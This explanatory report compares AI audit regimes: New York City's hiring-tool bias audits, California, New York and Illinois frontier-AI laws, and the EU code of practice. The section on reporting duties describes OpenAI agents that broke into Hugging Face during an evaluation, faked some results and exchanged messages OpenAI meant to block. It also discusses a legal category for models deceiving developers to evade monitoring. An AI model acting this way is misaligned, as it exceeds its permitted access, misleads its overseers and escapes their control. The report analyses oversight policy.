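New York City has required employers to get independent audits of some AI products since July 2023, so its law has a track record that newer laws lack. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, such as a program that scores job applications. California, New York State and Illinois have since passed laws on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Of these three states, only Illinois requires an audit, starting in 2028.

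### New York City's rule for hiring software

An employer may not use a covered tool for a job based in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The duty falls on the employer, although most employers rent the software from its developer. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lets several employers share an audit that pools their data. An employer can rely on a shared audit only if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

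The employer or the software company chooses and pays the auditor, and the city has no list of approved auditors. *The Rules of the City of New York* say that an auditor must not have helped to make, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the software company or have a financial interest in either. The audit fee presumably doesn't count as a financial interest, because otherwise no auditor could be paid.

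The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city that it uses the tool. It doesn't have to fix or stop using a tool that does badly, although other laws against discrimination still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

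### The impact ratio

The summary must give an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. This table uses invented figures for a tool that screened 400 people.

| Group | Applied | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
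|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 46 | 46% | 0.92 |
| Black men | 100 | 44 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Black women | 100 | 34 | 34% | 0.68 |

Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method may be harming a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and the city's law sets no minimum. In the example, the ratio is 0.85 for all women and 0.81 for all black applicants, so both pass. Only the combined groups show how badly black women did, much as in the 2017 face-analysis audit.

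For tools that score people instead of choosing them, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If half the men and half the women do, the ratio of the two shares is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top-scoring tenth and nearly everyone in it is a man.

### What an employer may decide for itself

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this happens when the employer considers only the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could therefore use the same program for the same kind of job and only one would need an audit, because the other could say that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview. Outsiders can't check that claim, and the employer doesn't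 have to register or explain its decision that the law doesn't apply.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers were obeying the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell students, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

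The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no such tool, or used one in a way the law doesn't cover. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, an effect of the law that would not show up in a search for audits. But 26 replies are too few to represent the rest, and an employer that had broken the law had little reason to answer.

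Other explanations would involve a breach. An employer might not have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have put the report where applicants were unlikely to find it. It might also have paid for an audit and withheld the result. Several auditors told researchers in a related study that clients had done this. Wright and colleagues know of an employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

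The law gives employers a reason to hide bad results. The highest fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 over a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs. The city could make a missing audit more informative by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. An investigator could then check the statement.

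### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) had identified 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. It found that 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Two of the six authors worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination.

The 53% counts audits with at least one ratio below 0.8, whereas *Null Compliance* counted individual ratios and found only nine of 386 below 0.8. The first figure can be much higher because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. For example, if an audit had 25 unrelated ratios, each with a 3% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would also be about 53%.

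Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose 40 more people in the invented example had not given their sex. If all 40 were women and none moved forward, the ratio for women would be 0.71 instead of 0.85. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit gave enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the applicants left out had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

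The law allows auditors to use "test data" instead of real applicants' records when there are too few of those records, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these audits, the auditor gave imaginary applicants random scores. Random scores tend to produce similar results for every group whatever the software does, so such an audit provides no information about the tool. In others, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

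The law also requires a new audit each year, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so applicants could no longer compare the two. The researchers want employers to send every audit to the city, which would keep them in one public place.

### How the city enforced the law

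In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

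The city had taken these companies' names from lists compiled by Cornell and the ACLU, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells such audits and produced a fifth of the reports in the ACLU researchers' collection. All 32 companies had published something, so the review can't show how many others should have published but didn't. The city also depended on students and campaigners, who had no official powers, to find the companies it checked.

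The city mostly waited for complaints, and people had trouble making them. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. So the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, especially since applicants may never learn that software has scored them.

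Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the city no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that it could but rarely did. The city replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised closer checks of published audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

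### State laws on the largest AI developers

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state.

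The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the laws list, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Meta's flirtatious chatbots, Grok's sexualised images and Instacart's price tests would not meet this definition.

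California and New York leave developers to report on themselves. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that supporters of audits had failed to keep audit requirements in either state's law.

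Few Illinois legislators opposed requiring outside audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

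The auditor is entitled to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The developer may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns allow. These limits are much tighter than the ones METR accepted at OpenAI, which could remove almost any non-public information. But Illinois officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy. The developer keeps the full version, and the attorney general, who enforces the law, might have to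 open a case to see what was removed.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change from earlier laws as a move towards independent verification. But the audit is fairly narrow. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. A developer could pass every year with a weak framework and a product that harms its customers in ways the law doesn't cover.

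### The European Union's code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show they are meeting their duties under the AI Act, though Meta refused when it came out. The code's safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to have qualified outsiders test them for severe risks. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and could not find any.

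The developer chooses the evaluators. It sends a detailed report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, including the evaluators' own reports where confidentiality agreements allow. The public gets summaries, and only where these would help people assess or reduce a severe risk.

The code also gives outsiders a way to apply for access. Developers who sign it agree to let a sufficient number of independent evaluators test released models free of charge, and to publish the criteria for choosing them. They promise not to sue these evaluators, or cut off their access, for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators protect users' data and follow the disclosure rules. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days.

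This is close to the safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024, but the company still decides whom to accept, and the promise doesn't clearly protect someone who never applied. It also concerns severe risks to society, so a reporter who wants to know whether a chatbot flirts with children would probably have to rely on an ordinary account.

| Law or code | Who audits | Who sees the full result | What the public sees | What uninvited outsiders can do |
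|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Auditor hired by the employer or software company | The auditor and whoever hired it | Summary with impact ratios | Complain to the city |
| California, SB 53 | No audit required | No audit result | Developer's own framework and reports | Report an incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | No audit required | No audit result | Developer's own framework and reports | No right to test |
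| Illinois, SB 315 | Auditor hired by the developer, from 2028 | Developer and auditor | Summary and redacted report | Report an incident |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators chosen by the developer | Developer, evaluators and, with limits, the AI Office | Summaries where needed | Apply to the developer for access |

None of the American laws gives outsiders a right to test an AI product. The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data from large online platforms, but it doesn't cover most chatbot conversations.

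### Why OpenAI did not have to report the July break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for half a year. Goyal and colleagues write that the break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting because the law defines a "critical safety incident" so narrowly. California's definition covers four kinds of event, and Illinois's is almost identical:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
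- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in is not known to have injured anyone, so it doesn't fit the first or third kind. It also fell far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that the second requires. The fourth doesn't require any harm, but it excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

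This exception covers only evaluations meant to test whether a model will deceive its developer, though Goyal and colleagues summarise it as if it covered any evaluation. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, but it measured how well they could hack other software, and nobody has suggested that its purpose was to see whether they would deceive OpenAI. They had also faked some results and exchanged messages that OpenAI meant to prevent. A regulator could therefore argue that the exception did not apply, but would still have to show that the agents were trying to get round OpenAI's controls and that this had materially increased a catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues are probably right that OpenAI had no duty to report, but mainly because the law requires a report only when the danger or harm is very great.

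A shorter deadline would not have made a difference, because an event outside the definition of an incident has no reporting deadline. For events that qualify, California gives developers 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. The EU's code sets a lower threshold and calls for companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

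A bill in Congress would also lower the threshold for reporting incidents. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed independent audits of large AI developers nationwide. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if this caused no harm. The July break-in would probably have had to be reported under that rule.

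Even when a company reports an incident, the public may learn very little. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom-of-information law. From 2029, the state will publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials only have to review reports from developers.

### Standards for auditors

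In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence their findings deserve, using four levels. At the first level, which is the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential information and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

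They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading companies. They also want each finding to expire automatically once the conditions it depended on change. The Illinois audit, by contrast, takes place only once a year, however often the company changes its products.

Brundage and colleagues take their model for supervising auditors from accounting. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues want their proposed oversight body for AI auditors to be a similar non-profit, with standards approved by the government. Under a weaker version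 of this idea in the congressional bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on whether auditors are still independent of the AI industry.

A supervisor of this kind could have helped in New York City, where an auditor can test a hiring tool with random scores and keep selling audits. But several of the people proposing such a supervisor work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI systems and could gain work if audits became compulsory.

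### Objections to compulsory audits

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the companies covered by the Illinois law. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used free computing worth about $400,000, which is 0.08% of the revenue at which the law starts to require audits. A full audit would cost more, but a developer that large could afford it. The objection is stronger for a small employer in New York City that uses one hiring program. Sharing an audit with other employers reduces the cost, but applicants may not be able to tell from it how the program performed at the company they are applying to.

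Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and New York City's experience supports that warning. One auditor there announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. One software company wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", which impact ratios cannot establish. A badly designed audit can therefore leave applicants worse informed than no audit, because employers can advertise the result.

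Auditors also depend on the clients who pay them. Illinois forbids a developer to tie the fee to the result, but a disappointed developer can hire another auditor the following year. Wright and colleagues cite good evidence that payment matters, from a 2013 study of pollution audits by the economist Esther Duflo and others. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the usual ones to falsely report that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

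AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on new ways to pay auditors, along with waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. But the Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that a central fund would be enough without random assignment and rechecking. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate.

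The government can avoid the problem of a paying client by testing products itself, as the Government Accountability Office did with four chatbots in November 2026.

The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Latham & Watkins point out that accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence from the companies. The Illinois ban on financial interests could exclude some of the most experienced specialists, depending on whether it covers past grants and paid testing. In New York City, a new market appeared once the law created demand, but only 11 auditors produced the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, and three of them produced more than half. Those auditors mostly had to divide one percentage by another, whereas an Illinois auditor will have to judge whether a company can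 keep its most powerful models under control.
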